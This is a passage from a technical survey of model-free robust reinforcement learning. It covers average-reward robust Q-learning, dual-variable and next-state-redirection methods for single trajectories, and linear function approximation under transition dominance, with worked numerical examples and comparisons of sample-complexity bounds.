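Everything so far relies on the discount factor to make the robust update a contraction. For systems that run indefinitely, such as queues and communication networks, the long-run average reward per step is often a better objective. Writing $\bar r$ for the best worst-case average, the robust Bellman equation becomes

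$$\bar r + Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \min_{q\,\in\,\mathcal U(s,a)}\sum_{s'}q(s')\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

Adding 1 to every entry of $Q$ adds 1 to both sides of the equation. The equation therefore cannot determine the overall level of the table, and the update does not shrink the distance between two tables that differ by a constant.

*Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Velasquez and colleagues, 2023) keeps the table from drifting by subtracting an offset, such as the value of a reference state, at every step. It uses unbiased multilevel estimators for R-contamination, TV, chi-square, KL and Wasserstein sets. It proves convergence in the limit but gives no rate.

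*Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2025) obtains a convergence rate by measuring distance in a way that ignores any constant added to every entry. The simplest such measure is the span, the largest entry minus the smallest. Suppose any two next-state distributions that nature can choose, at any two state-action pairs, share at least $c$ of their probability. If two value functions differ by $D$, the averages of $D$ under two such distributions differ by at most $1-c$ times the span of $D$. One robust update therefore reduces the span of the difference between two Q-tables to at most $1-c$ times its previous value.

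The radius also matters, because a TV radius of $\sigma$ can reduce the overlap between two distributions by $2\sigma$. If the nominal distributions share 0.5 and the radius is 0.1, the overlap is still at least 0.3, but with a radius of 0.25 it could disappear. Xu and colleagues require overlap only after several steps, under any sequence of policies, and construct a more elaborate measure for that case. They also assume that under the nominal model every deterministic policy can reach every state from every other and does not get locked into a fixed cycle. Their Q-learning algorithm uses a simulator and a truncated multilevel estimator for TV and Wasserstein sets, and it needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ draws, up to logarithmic factors. The constants depend on the contraction factor, so the bound can be very large when the overlap is small.

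*Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2025) uses Halpern iteration, which does not require a strict contraction. Each new table is a weighted average of the starting table and the latest robust update, and the iteration converges as long as the update never increases the distance between tables. The learner estimates the change in the robust update from one table to the next, which is small when the tables are close. Truncated multilevel sampling extends the method to KL and chi-square sets.

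Lu, Chen and Si (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, go back to discounted problems with $\gamma$ close to 1. The average reward is roughly $1-\gamma$ times the discounted value, with an error of order $(1-\gamma)H$, where $H$ is the span of the values that solve the average-reward equation. For an error of $\varepsilon$, $1-\gamma$ has to be of order $\varepsilon/H$. Substituting this into a discounted bound with $(1-\gamma)^{-4}$ would give a total of order $H^2/\varepsilon^4$. Lu and colleagues avoid the extra factor by showing that the span of the robust discounted values never exceeds $2H$, however close $\gamma$ is to 1. Their bound for learning a policy is of order

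$$\frac{SA\,H^2}{p_{\min}^2\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

For KL sets, they assume a small radius and a weakly communicating nominal model, meaning that, apart from states the process eventually leaves for good under every policy, some policy leads from any state to any other. For TV and Wasserstein sets, any positive radius is enough, with no condition on the nominal model, because nature can send the learner from any state towards the least favourable one with some probability at every step. No starting state therefore keeps a lasting advantage. This interference also helps mix the process, whereas Xu and colleagues need a small radius to keep it well mixed.

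The bound under the weaker assumptions is much larger. Lu and colleagues list a result by Yang and colleagues for TV sets of order $SA(H+\sigma H^2)/\varepsilon^2$, which does not depend on $p_{\min}$. That result requires every policy to eventually settle into a single group of states. With $H=10$, $\sigma=0.2$, $p_{\min}=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the bound under the weaker assumptions is $10^6$ draws per state-action pair, compared with 30 for the result by Yang and colleagues, ignoring constants and logarithms.

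## Learning from a single trajectory with a table of values

The methods in the previous section use a simulator to draw several next states from the same state-action pair. On a single trajectory, the learner gets another next state for a pair only when it revisits that pair, and by then the Q-table has changed.

### What a learner loses without a simulator

A minibatch estimate needs several sampled next states evaluated under the same value function. On a trajectory, the learner could save the last $n$ next states from each state-action pair and treat them as a batch. This requires storing $n$ numbers per pair, and the upward bias of a batch of size $n$ remains however long the run lasts.

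The learner also can't control how often each state-action pair is sampled. A simulator can divide its draws evenly among the $SA$ pairs, but on a trajectory the behaviour policy and the dynamics determine which pairs are visited. The share of time at the least-visited pair, $\mu_{\min}$, is at most $1/(SA)$ and can be far smaller. For example, suppose a corridor has eleven states and two actions. One action moves the learner a step forward and the other sends it back to the start, and in the last state both actions lead back. If the behaviour policy chooses between the actions with equal probability, the learner takes each action in the last state only once in 4,094 steps on average. Even sampling would give every pair one step in 22, so the trajectory has to be about 186 times longer to supply as many draws from the rarest pair.

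Successive transitions are also correlated. Jiao and Li measure this by the mixing time $t_{\text{mix}}$, the smallest number of steps after which the distribution of the current state-action pair is within a TV distance of 1/4 of its long-run distribution, whatever the starting pair. The finite-sample results below all assume that this distribution converges to the long-run one at a geometric rate from any starting pair, which rules out behaviour policies that get stuck in one part of the state space.

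Correlation costs less than one might expect. For ordinary Q-learning on a trajectory, Jiao and Li quote a bound of order

$$\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2} + \frac{t_{\text{mix}}}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)}.$$

The mixing time appears only in the second term, which does not grow as the target error $\varepsilon$ shrinks. When $\varepsilon$ is small, rarely visited state-action pairs are the main reason many samples are needed.

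A robust learner has to keep some information about the nominal distribution $p$ between visits, without storing $p$ itself. It can keep a running estimate of the dual variable or a rule for altering the next state it observes.

### Learning the dual variable alongside the Q-table

Liang and colleagues take the first approach for the Cressie–Read divergences. A number $k$ indexes the family: $k=2$ gives chi-square, and KL is the limit as $k$ approaches 1. For $k>1$ and radius $\rho$ in their convention, the worst-case value is

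$$\max_{\eta}\Bigl\{\eta - c_k\,\mathbb{E}_p\bigl[(\eta-V(s'))_+^{k_*}\bigr]^{1/k_*}\Bigr\},\qquad k_*=\frac{k}{k-1},\quad c_k=\bigl(1+k(k-1)\rho\bigr)^{1/k}.$$

At a fixed radius, a larger $k$ gives a smaller uncertainty set and a less cautious policy. For $k=2$ and $\rho=\delta/2$, the dual is the chi-square dual from the first section, with $c=\sqrt{1+\delta}$.

The slope of the chi-square objective in $\eta$ is $1-cZ_2/\sqrt{Z_1}$, where $Z_1$ is the average of $(\eta-V(s'))_+^2$ and $Z_2$ is the average of $(\eta-V(s'))_+$. For every state-action pair, the algorithm keeps estimates of $Z_1$, $Z_2$ and $\eta$ along with the Q-value. After each transition, it updates the entries for the visited pair.

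1. It moves the averages a little towards the new observation: $Z_1\leftarrow(1-\zeta_1)Z_1+\zeta_1(\eta-V(s'))_+^2$, and likewise for $Z_2$ without the square.
2. It moves the dual variable uphill: $\eta\leftarrow\eta+\zeta_2\bigl(1-cZ_2/\sqrt{Z_1}\bigr)$.
3. It updates the Q-value: $Q\leftarrow(1-\zeta_3)Q+\zeta_3\bigl[r+\gamma(\eta-c\sqrt{Z_1})\bigr]$.

In the running example (values 0, 5 and 10, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5) and a chi-square radius of 0.16, the estimates should settle at $\eta=16.26$, $Z_1=110.6$ and $Z_2=9.76$. The bracketed term after $\gamma$ is then $16.26-1.077\times10.51=4.94$, the correct worst-case value.

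The averages in step 1 are needed because the slope contains a square root. If the learner used only the latest draw instead, the ratio $Z_2/\sqrt{Z_1}$ would be 1 for every draw below $\eta$, so the slope would be $-0.077$ for those draws and 1 for the others. The dual variable would settle near 10, and the target would average $10-1.077\times3.5=6.23$, not far below the nominal mean of 6.5.

The three step sizes must shrink at different rates, with $\zeta_1$ the largest in the long run and $\zeta_3$ the smallest. The $\eta$ values and the Q-table then hardly change while the averages adjust, and the Q-table hardly changes while $\eta$ adjusts. Under these conditions, Liang and colleagues proved that all four quantities converge to the correct values with probability 1. Their proof extends the standard two-timescale theory to three timescales, but does not give a convergence rate.

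The guarantee concerns only the long run, and the separation can take a while to appear. In their main experiment, Liang and colleagues set $\gamma=0.9$ and used

$$\zeta_1=\frac{1}{1+0.1\,t^{0.6}},\qquad \zeta_2=\frac{1}{1+0.01\,t^{0.8}},\qquad \zeta_3=\frac{1}{1+0.005\,t}.$$

With these choices, $\zeta_1$ is smaller than $\zeta_2$ for the first 100,000 steps. When training ends after 3 million steps, $\zeta_1$ is only about twice as large as $\zeta_2$.

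### Why the dual variable has to settle before the Q-table

The worst-case value is the maximum of the dual objective, so any $\eta$ other than the maximiser gives a value that is too low. With exact averages and $\eta=10$ instead of 16.26, the target in the running example is 4.35 instead of 4.94. An error of 0.59 at every state-action pair could grow to 5.3 in the final Q-values at $\gamma=0.9$. Unlike the plug-in bias, this error is downward, and it disappears once $\eta$ reaches the maximiser.

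However, the best $\eta$ depends on the Q-table. The contraction argument requires the learner's target to be close to the robust update of the current table. If the table changes as fast as $\eta$, the learner keeps aiming at an out-of-date maximum, and the target is no longer close to that update. Another reason Liang and colleagues chose $\eta$ for the faster loop is that it is easier to learn than the Q-values. In an (s,a)-rectangular problem with the table fixed, each state-action pair has a separate maximisation over $\eta$, while the Q-values all depend on each other.

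A small radius slows the convergence of $\eta$ because it makes the dual objective nearly flat around its maximum. In the running example, the slope changes by only 0.014 per unit of $\eta$, so each visit closes a fraction of the gap equal to about 0.014 times the step size. The flatness also means that errors in $\eta$ have little effect on the target, which is only 0.007 lower when $\eta$ is one unit off.

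### Where the chi-square gradient becomes 0/0

The convergence proof assumes that the slope is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes at a bounded rate. Mandal and colleagues point out that this condition does not hold automatically. If $\eta$ is at or below the lowest possible next-state value, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are both zero and the ratio in the slope is 0/0. The objective has a kink at that lowest value, where its slope drops from 1 on the left to $1-c\sqrt{p_{\text{low}}}$ on the right, and $p_{\text{low}}$ is the probability of that value. The slope on the right is 0.52 in the running example, so the slope jumps and is not Lipschitz there.

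In the running example, $\eta$ only passes through the kink on its way to 16.26. When an action's outcome is deterministic, the maximum is at the kink. If the next state is always worth 5, the objective rises with slope 1 up to $\eta=5$ and falls with slope $-0.077$ after it, so $\eta$ should converge to the point where the ratio is undefined. Many standard test problems have deterministic transitions. The theorem may still be true for them, because the slopes on both sides push $\eta$ towards the maximum, but it would need a different proof.

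The published algorithm starts $Q$, $\eta$ and both averages at zero, so its first update divides zero by zero unless the code sets the slope to 1 in that case. Mandal and colleagues avoid the ratio by removing the square root before they sample. The next section describes their method.

Similar doubts apply to the only available convergence rate. *Accelerated Multi-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2024) treats the chi-square version as a system of equations in $Q$, $\eta$, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, and obtains a rate of about $1/t$ if the dual gradient is strongly monotone, meaning that it falls at some minimum rate as $\eta$ increases. The paper says only that this condition can hold under additional assumptions on the uncertainty set. The condition fails for an action with a deterministic outcome, because the gradient is then constant on each side of the maximum.

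### Experiments with the three-timescale algorithm

Liang and colleagues tested their algorithm on a small cliff-walking grid. A robot must reach a goal with a reward of 5 while avoiding a row of water squares, each with a penalty of 1. Wind pushes the robot in a random direction with a probability of 0.5 during training and 0.5 to 0.9 in the tests. Policies trained with a larger radius moved away from the water before heading for the goal, so they took longer to arrive. A radius of 1.0 gave the best returns for wind probabilities from 0.6 to 0.8, and a radius of 1.5 gave the best returns at 0.9.

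The robust policies also beat the ordinary one at a wind probability of 0.5, the training value. A fully converged ordinary Q-learner would have the highest possible discounted return there, so either the ordinary policy was not yet optimal or the reported returns were undiscounted. Some of the robust policies' advantage at higher wind probabilities may have the same cause.

Even with the best of several values of $R$, the R-contaminated learner did only about as well as ordinary Q-learning, and it did worse at wind probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9. Liang and colleagues attribute this to excessive conservatism. The equivalence shown earlier suggests a simpler explanation, that R-contamination mostly shortens the horizon.

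They also tracked the estimated value of the starting state over 100 random seeds. The estimate approached the true robust value about as fast as a model-based method, and the non-robust baseline converged at a similar rate. With the same step sizes for the Q-table, the multilevel method of Liu and colleagues converged more slowly and stayed far from the true value. These results are much more encouraging than the theory, although they come from a grid with only a few states.

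For larger problems, Liang and colleagues trained neural networks for $Q$ and $\eta$ with only two timescales. When tested with random actions or weakened motors on CartPole and LunarLander, this version did about as well as other robust methods, while non-robust learners deteriorated quickly. They acknowledge that using two timescales can leave $\eta$ away from its optimum and lower the target further. The networks may therefore have learned a more cautious policy than the stated radius implies.

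### Replacing the radius with a penalty

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes without Model Estimation*, change the problem so that the square root never appears. Nature may choose any distribution $q$, but it pays $\lambda$ for each unit of divergence from $p$. For the chi-square divergence, the penalised worst-case value is

$$\min_q\Bigl\{\sum_{s'}q(s')V(s')+\lambda\,\chi^2(q,p)\Bigr\} = \max_\eta\Bigl\{\eta+\lambda-\frac{1}{4\lambda}\mathbb{E}_p\bigl[(\eta+2\lambda-V(s'))_+^2\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

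The designer fixes $\lambda$ in advance, and a small $\lambda$ means a strong opponent. For a given $\eta$, the objective depends on the nominal distribution only through an average, so one draw gives unbiased estimates of both the objective and its slope, and the learner no longer needs $Z_1$ and $Z_2$. As long as no probability reaches zero, the best $\eta$ is the nominal mean, and the penalised value is the mean minus $\text{variance}/(4\lambda)$. In the running example, $\lambda=2.44$ gives $6.5-15.25/9.76=4.94$.

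Yang and colleagues fix $\lambda$ because, in the problem with a radius, $\lambda$ is a second dual variable and the gradients are unbounded as it approaches zero. With a small radius $\delta$, the best $\lambda$ is $\sqrt{\text{variance}/(4\delta)}$, which is zero for an action whose outcome is certain. The same case causes the 0/0 in the method of Liang and colleagues.

Yang and colleagues proved that for any radius and any given distribution over starting states, some $\lambda$ gives the penalised problem the same optimal value as the original. The Q-tables can still differ, because a radius lowers the mean in proportion to the standard deviation and a penalty lowers it in proportion to the variance. A radius of 0.16 and a penalty of 2.44 give the same result in the running example, but for an action with half the standard deviation, the radius subtracts 0.78 and the penalty only 0.39.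 A penalised learner is therefore more tolerant of small risks and may choose a different policy.

With a simulator, Yang and colleagues reset $\eta$ to zero before each Q-update and run many gradient steps on it. They need on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ Q-updates and $1/\varepsilon^2$ gradient steps per update, so the total number of gradient steps is of order $1/\varepsilon^4$. They found the natural alternative, starting each search from the previous $\eta$, hard to analyse because the value function keeps changing.

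Their trajectory version starts from the previous $\eta$ and makes one Q-update and one gradient step at each visit. It needs stronger assumptions. The best $\eta$ must lie in a known bounded range, and the objective must be smooth and curve downwards enough to pull $\eta$ back towards the maximum in proportion to its distance. For chi-square, Yang and colleagues verified the last condition with a constant of $1/(6(\lambda+1/(1-\gamma)))$. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=2.44$ this is about 1/615, so the guaranteed pull is weak. They also showed that the best $\eta$ never moves by more than the largest change in the value function, so $\eta$ can keep up with a slowly changing table.

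According to Jiao and Li, the resulting error shrinks like $t^{-1/3}$ for chi-square, compared with $t^{-1/2}$ for ordinary Q-learning. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many transitions instead of four. They say the rate is slower because the dual variable must converge faster than the Q-function.

A rough calculation gives the same exponent. Suppose the step size is $1/t$ for the Q-table and $t^{-a}$ for $\eta$, with $a<1$. The noise in $\eta$ is then of order $t^{-a/2}$, and its lag behind the moving maximum is of order $t^{-(1-a)}$. Both are $t^{-1/3}$ when $a=2/3$. But $\eta$ is close to a maximum, so an error in $\eta$ affects the target only through its square, and the true rate may be better than the proven one.

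### Redirecting the observed next state

Jiao and Li do not use a dual variable. In a TV set, nature moves probability from the best next states to the worst one, and a learner can imitate this by sometimes updating as if it had reached the worst state. Let $s_{\min}$ be the state with the lowest value, and choose a threshold $\tau$ such that next states with values above $\tau$ have total probability less than the radius $\sigma$, while those with values of at least $\tau$ have total probability at least $\sigma$. The learner then treats the observed next state $x$ as follows.

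- If $V(x)<\tau$, it keeps $x$.
- If $V(x)>\tau$, it replaces $x$ with $s_{\min}$.
- If $V(x)=\tau$, it replaces $x$ with $s_{\min}$ with a probability that brings the total amount moved to exactly $\sigma$.

The learner then makes an ordinary Q-learning update with the surrogate state. In the running example with radius 0.2, the threshold is 10, which has probability 0.5, so the learner redirects a next state worth 10 to the worst state with probability $0.2/0.5=0.4$ and keeps it otherwise. The surrogate is worth 0, 5 or 10 with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so its mean is 4.5, the correct worst-case value. With radius 0.6, the threshold is 5. The learner redirects every next state worth 10 and redirects those worth 5 with probability $0.1/0.3=1/3$, which gives a mean of 1, as in the earlier hand calculation.

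R-contamination also moves a fixed share of probability to the worst state, but it takes that share from next states regardless of their value, while the threshold rule takes it only from those with the highest values.

The learner could avoid the noise from the coin toss by replacing each 10 with the average value of 6, instead of redirecting it with probability 0.4. The mean would still be 4.5, but the variance of the next-state value would fall from 17.25 to 5.25.

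### Estimating the threshold

The learner has to estimate the threshold from the trajectory, and a small error in the estimate can cause a large error in the result. In the running example, a rule that redirects all probability above the threshold would move 0.5 of probability and give 1.5 if the estimate were 9.99, but would move nothing and give 6.5 if it were 10.01.

Jiao and Li therefore estimate an interval with ends $\tau^L$ and $\tau^R$, together with the probabilities $\hat p^L$ and $\hat p^R$ that the next-state value exceeds each end. The learner keeps next states worth at most $\tau^L$ and redirects those worth more than $\tau^R$. In between, it redirects with probability

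$$\frac{\sigma-\hat p^R}{\hat p^L-\hat p^R}.$$

This makes the total probability moved equal $\sigma$, up to the errors in the two estimates, even if the interval is still fairly wide.

The learner finds each pair's interval by bisection. Over the next $N$ visits to the pair, it counts how many of the next states are worth more than the midpoint. The midpoint becomes the new lower end if that fraction is at least $\sigma$, and the new upper end if the fraction is at most $\sigma$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, the interval initially runs from $-0.1$ to 10. In the running example, about 80% of next states exceed the first midpoint, 4.95, so the lower end moves up. About half exceed the second, 7.475, so it moves up again. The interval from 7.475 to 10 contains only the value 10, and the formula already gives $0.2/0.5=0.4$.

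The remaining error comes from the counts. With $N=100$, the estimate of 0.5 could easily be 0.45, which would raise the redirection probability to 0.44 and lower the worst-case value to 4.28.

### Stages and memory

The correct threshold depends on the value function, so the value function must stay fixed while the learner counts. Jiao and Li divide the run into $K$ stages and write $V_k$ for the value function at the end of stage $k$. During stage $k$, the learner uses each transition for two purposes.

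- It updates the Q-table with the target $r+\gamma V_{k-2}(x')$, where $x'$ is the surrogate state. The thresholds for $V_{k-2}$ come from stage $k-1$.
- It helps to estimate the thresholds for $V_{k-1}$, which the learner will use in stage $k+1$.

The learner therefore never uses a threshold on the transitions that produced it. The drawback is that each stage uses an older value function, so the initial error shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ only once every two stages.

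The schedule looks wasteful in practice. The value functions $V_{-1}$ and $V_0$ are both zero, so in the first two stages the Q-table learns only immediate rewards. With $\gamma=0.9$, a target error of 0.5, the constants from Jiao and Li's simulations and a million transitions, there are 144 stages and the first takes about 77% of the run. Their bound ignores factors of this size, but users of the algorithm would want a shorter first stage. The formulas for the stage lengths and step sizes also require the total number of transitions and $\mu_{\min}$, which users seldom know in advance.

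The learner stores eleven numbers per state-action pair, whatever the number of states $S$: the Q-value, the two thresholds and the redirection probability from the previous stage, and seven numbers for the bisection in progress. A full transition model needs $S$ numbers per pair, so the saving is large if each action can lead to thousands of states. In a grid where each action can lead to four or five neighbours, a learner that stores only the observed next states and their counts needs no more memory than the eleven-number method.

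### How many transitions the method needs

Jiao and Li proved that, with high probability, every Q-value is within $\varepsilon$ of the robust Q-function after a number of transitions of order

$$\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}}\Bigl[\frac{1}{m\,(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}+\frac{t_{\text{mix}}}{1-\gamma}\Bigr],$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $m$ is the larger of $1-\gamma$ and the radius $\sigma$. The result holds for any TV radius between 0 and 1, any $\gamma\ge1/2$ and any $\varepsilon$ below 1. For a radius below $1-\gamma$, it matches the bound for ordinary Q-learning. For a larger radius, the first term is smaller by a factor of $\sigma/(1-\gamma)$, because a strong opponent compresses the range of values.

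The proof splits the error at the end of a stage into three parts.

- **Propagated error** comes from the older value function in the target. Nature's worst choice against $V_{k-2}$ may differ from its choice against the optimal values. Jiao and Li bound the effect from above and below by letting nature use the same distribution against both, much as in the contraction proof in the first section.
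- **Sampling noise** arises because each update uses one surrogate state instead of the average over all of them. In ordinary Q-learning, the same transition probabilities generate this noise and carry it forward. Here the worst-case distribution changes from stage to stage, which makes the accumulated noise harder to bound.
- **Resampling bias** is the difference between the surrogate's distribution and the true worst case. It comes from errors in the thresholds and has no counterpart in ordinary Q-learning.

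The resampling bias shows where the bound comes from, leaving logarithms aside. Each stage lasts about $(1-\gamma)T$ steps, where $T$ is the length of the run, so the rarest pair gets about $N=\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)T$ visits. The estimated probabilities near the threshold are then off by about $\sqrt{m/N}$. The values span a range of about $1/m$, so the worst-case value is off by about $1/\sqrt{mN}$. Accumulation over the stages multiplies this by $1/(1-\gamma)$, which gives

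$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)^3\,m\,T}}.$$

Setting this equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for $T$ gives the first term of the bound. The sampling noise is of the same order, so estimating the thresholds adds at most a constant or logarithmic factor.

Jiao and Li extend the lower bound of Shi and colleagues to trajectories by replacing $SA$ with $1/\mu_{\min}$. Their own upper bound is higher by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Li and colleagues had already proved that plain Q-learning cannot avoid this factor in ordinary MDPs. Jiao and Li conjecture that the same is true in the robust case, but nobody has proved it. In ordinary MDPs, model-free methods can avoid the factor by using variance reduction. Whether variance reduction would also work with surrogate states is an open question.

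The table compares the methods for $\mu_{\min}=0.01$, $t_{\text{mix}}=100$, $\gamma=0.9$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and a TV radius of 0.2, leaving out constants, logarithms and the dependence on $\lambda$.

| Method | Uncertainty set | Numbers per pair | Proven rate | Transitions in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | none | 1 | $t^{-1/2}$ | $4\times10^6$ |
| Liang and colleagues | Cressie–Read | 4 | none | no bound |
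| Yang and colleagues | chi-square penalty | 2 | $t^{-1/3}$ | $2\times10^{34}$ |
| Jiao and Li | TV | 11 | $t^{-1/2}$ | $2\times10^6$ |

The figure for Yang and colleagues comes from a bound that Jiao and Li report as being of order $\bigl((1-\gamma)^{-6}+t_{\text{mix}}^3\bigr)/\bigl(\mu_{\min}^9\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^9\bigr)$. It reflects a loose proof and does not predict how the algorithm would perform. The two bounds also concern different problems, so they do not show that redirecting states is inherently better than learning a dual variable.

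Redirection is also harder to extend to other uncertainty sets. In the chi-square set of the running example, nature raises the probability of the lowest outcome and also that of the middle one, from 0.30 to 0.35, so redirecting only to the worst state cannot reproduce the resulting distribution. Jiao and Li leave other sets to future work.

### Simulations of the bound

Jiao and Li ran simulations to check how the number of transitions needed grows with the parameters. The simulated problem has two states, one with reward 1 and one with reward 0. Both actions have the same effect, so there is no policy to learn and the task is only to estimate the values. For each setting, they searched for the shortest run that brought every Q-value within 0.5 of the truth in at least 48 of 50 trials.

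As $1/(1-\gamma)$ rose from 5 to 30, the required length grew roughly like $(1-\gamma)^{-4}$ with a radius of 0.001 and $(1-\gamma)^{-3}$ with a radius of 0.2. The bound has the same exponents if $\mu_{\min}$ stays fixed, but on this trajectory $\mu_{\min}$ changes with $\gamma$. The stated transition probabilities imply that the trajectory spends about 0.1% of its time in the rewarding state when $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 5 and 0.9% when it is 30. This increase should lower both exponents by about one unless the plotted lengths were adjusted for it. Logarithmic factors may explain part of the difference.

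At $\gamma=0.95$, the required length fell as the radius rose from 0.1 to 0.6, following the curve $c_1/\sigma+c_2$. Part of this fall comes from measuring the error in absolute terms. The value of the rewarding state drops from 6.2 to 1.6 over that range, so an error of 0.5 rises from 8% to 32% of the value. The simulations support the scaling of the bound but do not show how the method compares in practice, because Jiao and Li did not run other algorithms on this problem or test a learned policy in a changed environment.

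## Using linear function approximation

The methods so far store at least one number for every state-action pair. This is impossible when there are too many states to list, for example when a state consists of continuous measurements. With linear function approximation, the designer chooses a short list of features, which are numbers computed from the state and action, and the learner approximates the Q-function by a weighted sum of them:

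$$Q(s,a)\approx\phi(s,a)^\top\theta.$$

The feature vector $\phi(s,a)$ is fixed, and the learner learns only the weights $\theta$. A table is the special case with one feature per state-action pair, equal to 1 at that pair and 0 elsewhere.

### How projection can undo the contraction

The robust Bellman update of a weighted sum of features is usually not a weighted sum of the same features. The learner therefore projects the result by choosing the weights that minimise the mean squared error. Each state-action pair counts in proportion to how often it occurs in the data.

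The robust update shrinks the largest gap between two Q-tables. Projection onto the linear function class never increases the mean squared gap, but it can increase the largest one. In ordinary policy evaluation, the projected update still shrinks the mean squared gap if the data come from the policy under evaluation, because averaging over next states doesn't increase that gap and discounting shrinks it. This argument fails in a robust problem because the update averages over next states from the worst-case model, while the data come from the nominal model.

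A small example shows the effect. There are two states, A and B, with one action and no rewards, so the true robust value of both is zero. From either state, the next state is B with probability 0.1 and A otherwise. The only feature is 1 in A and 2 in B, so a weight $w$ gives the values $w$ and $2w$, and $w=0$ represents the true values exactly. Nature can raise the probability of B to 0.3, which requires a TV radius of 0.2 or a chi-square radius of 0.44. Let $\gamma=0.95$ and start from $w=-1$.

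1. B now has the lower value, so nature raises its probability to 0.3. The worst-case value is $0.7\times(-1)+0.3\times(-2)=-1.3$.
2. Discounting gives $-1.235$ in both states. The largest error has fallen from 2 to 1.235, as the contraction property guarantees.
3. No weight gives both states the value $-1.235$. The best fit, counting A nine times as heavily as B, is $w=-1.235\times1.1/1.3=-1.045$.

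The weight has moved 4.5% further from zero. Each later round moves it another 4.5%, so after 100 rounds it is about $-82$. Without nature, the first round would have moved the weight to $-0.884$ and the iteration would converge. With nature, the iteration still converges if the weight starts positive, because nature then chooses A.

### Limiting nature to what the behaviour policy does

Tamar, Xu and Mannor (2013), in *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning*, found a condition that prevents this. Let $\hat p$ be the next-state distribution that generates the data, under the nominal model and the behaviour policy. There must be a number $\kappa<1$ such that every distribution $q$ open to nature under the evaluated policy satisfies

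$$\gamma\,q(s')\le\kappa\,\hat p(s')\quad\text{for every next state } s'.$$

The proof extends the contraction argument from the first section. For two value functions $V$ and $W$, the worst-case values at a state differ by at most the average of $|V-W|$ under some $q$ in the set. Under the condition, $\kappa\hat p$ can replace $\gamma q$ in the discounted average, and averaging under $\hat p$ does not increase the mean squared gap. The projected update therefore shrinks this gap by a factor of $\kappa$. The final error is at most $1/(1-\kappa)$ times the error of the best fit to the true robust values.

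This transition-dominance condition is very restrictive. If the process never ends, summing both sides over next states gives $\gamma\le\kappa$. At $\gamma=0.95$, $\kappa$ must therefore lie between 0.95 and 1, and nature can raise no next-state probability by more than 5.3% of its nominal value. In the running example (values 0, 5 and 10, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5), the probability of the lowest value can rise only from 0.2 to 0.2105. The worst-case value cannot fall below 6.32 for any shape of uncertainty set, compared with a nominal mean of 6.5. A chi-square set would need a radius below 0.0007 instead of the 0.16 used so far. A TV or R-contamination set that can assign probability to a next state with zero nominal probability violates the condition at every radius.

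The condition also restricts the behaviour policy. For Q-values, the next "state" is a state-action pair, so the behaviour policy must often choose the same next action as the evaluated policy. At $\gamma=0.95$ it must do so more than 95% of the time, even with no uncertainty about the transitions. A single behaviour policy cannot do this for two policies that choose different actions in the same state. The condition therefore suits methods that evaluate one policy at a time with fresh data, and rules out Q-learning from one fixed behaviour policy, because the greedy action keeps changing.

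Tamar and colleagues acknowledge that the condition may look restrictive, but they give two exceptions. The first is that transitions to a terminal state don't have to satisfy it. In optimal stopping problems, where the only choice is when to end the process, the condition therefore holds for every stopping policy if it holds for data from a policy that never stops. The second exception is approximation by averages, in which each fitted value is a weighted average of the values being fitted, as when the designer groups similar states together. This projection never increases the largest gap between two value functions, so the usual contraction still holds. Tamar and colleagues also report that the iteration can diverge even if the condition fails at only one state and the learner stores that state's value exactly.

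They tested their method on American put options, where the holder decides when to sell an asset at a fixed price. In each period the asset price went up or down by a fixed factor. They estimated the probability of a rise from simulated price histories and used its confidence interval as the uncertainty set. On average over 200 experiments, the robust policy earned more than the non-robust one at the low percentiles of the payoff and less at the high ones. If a rise has an estimated probability of 0.5 and $\gamma=0.95$, dominance requires the interval to lie between 0.474 and 0.526. A 95% interval that narrow requires about 1,400 observed price moves.

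The method uses sampled states, but it is not model-free. It has to solve the inner minimisation at every sampled transition, which requires a model, as Tamar and colleagues say.

### Early methods that replace the model with a fixed region

Roy and colleagues' proxy region removes the need for a model by dropping the requirement that probabilities stay between 0 and 1. With linear features, their convergence theorem needs transition dominance and a second condition, $\kappa^2+\gamma^2\beta^2<\frac12$. Here $\beta$ measures how far the proxy region extends beyond the true one, now in a norm weighted by state frequencies and divided by the frequency of the rarest state. Because $\kappa$ is at least $\gamma$ in a process that never ends, the second condition requires a discount factor below 0.71. If the proxy region matches the true one, $\kappa<1$ is enough.

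Dividing by the rarest frequency makes the theorem restrictive in large problems. Suppose some pair can never reach the rarest state, but the proxy region still lets nature subtract $\sigma$ from that state's probability. Then $\beta$ is at least $\sigma$ divided by the square root of the state's frequency. With a frequency of one in 10,000, $\beta$ is at least $100\sigma$, and even at $\gamma=0.5$ the theorem would allow a radius of only about 0.01.

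Panaganti and Kalathil (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Least Squares Policy Iteration with Provable Performance Guarantees*, use the same kind of region in a method that learns from rewards several steps ahead. The exact multi-step update is hard to estimate because it nests one worst case inside another, so they instead apply the penalty for nature to the current value function at every step. If the region is exact, this update leaves the true robust values unchanged. Their algorithm then alternates between two steps.

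1. It follows the current policy and keeps running averages of products of features, rewards and penalties. A least-squares formula turns these averages into new weights, and this continues until the weights settle.
2. It switches to the policy that is greedy for the resulting Q-function.

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much weight later steps get. With an exact region, the projected multi-step update is a contraction with factor

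$$c=\frac{\kappa(2-\lambda)}{1-\kappa\lambda},$$

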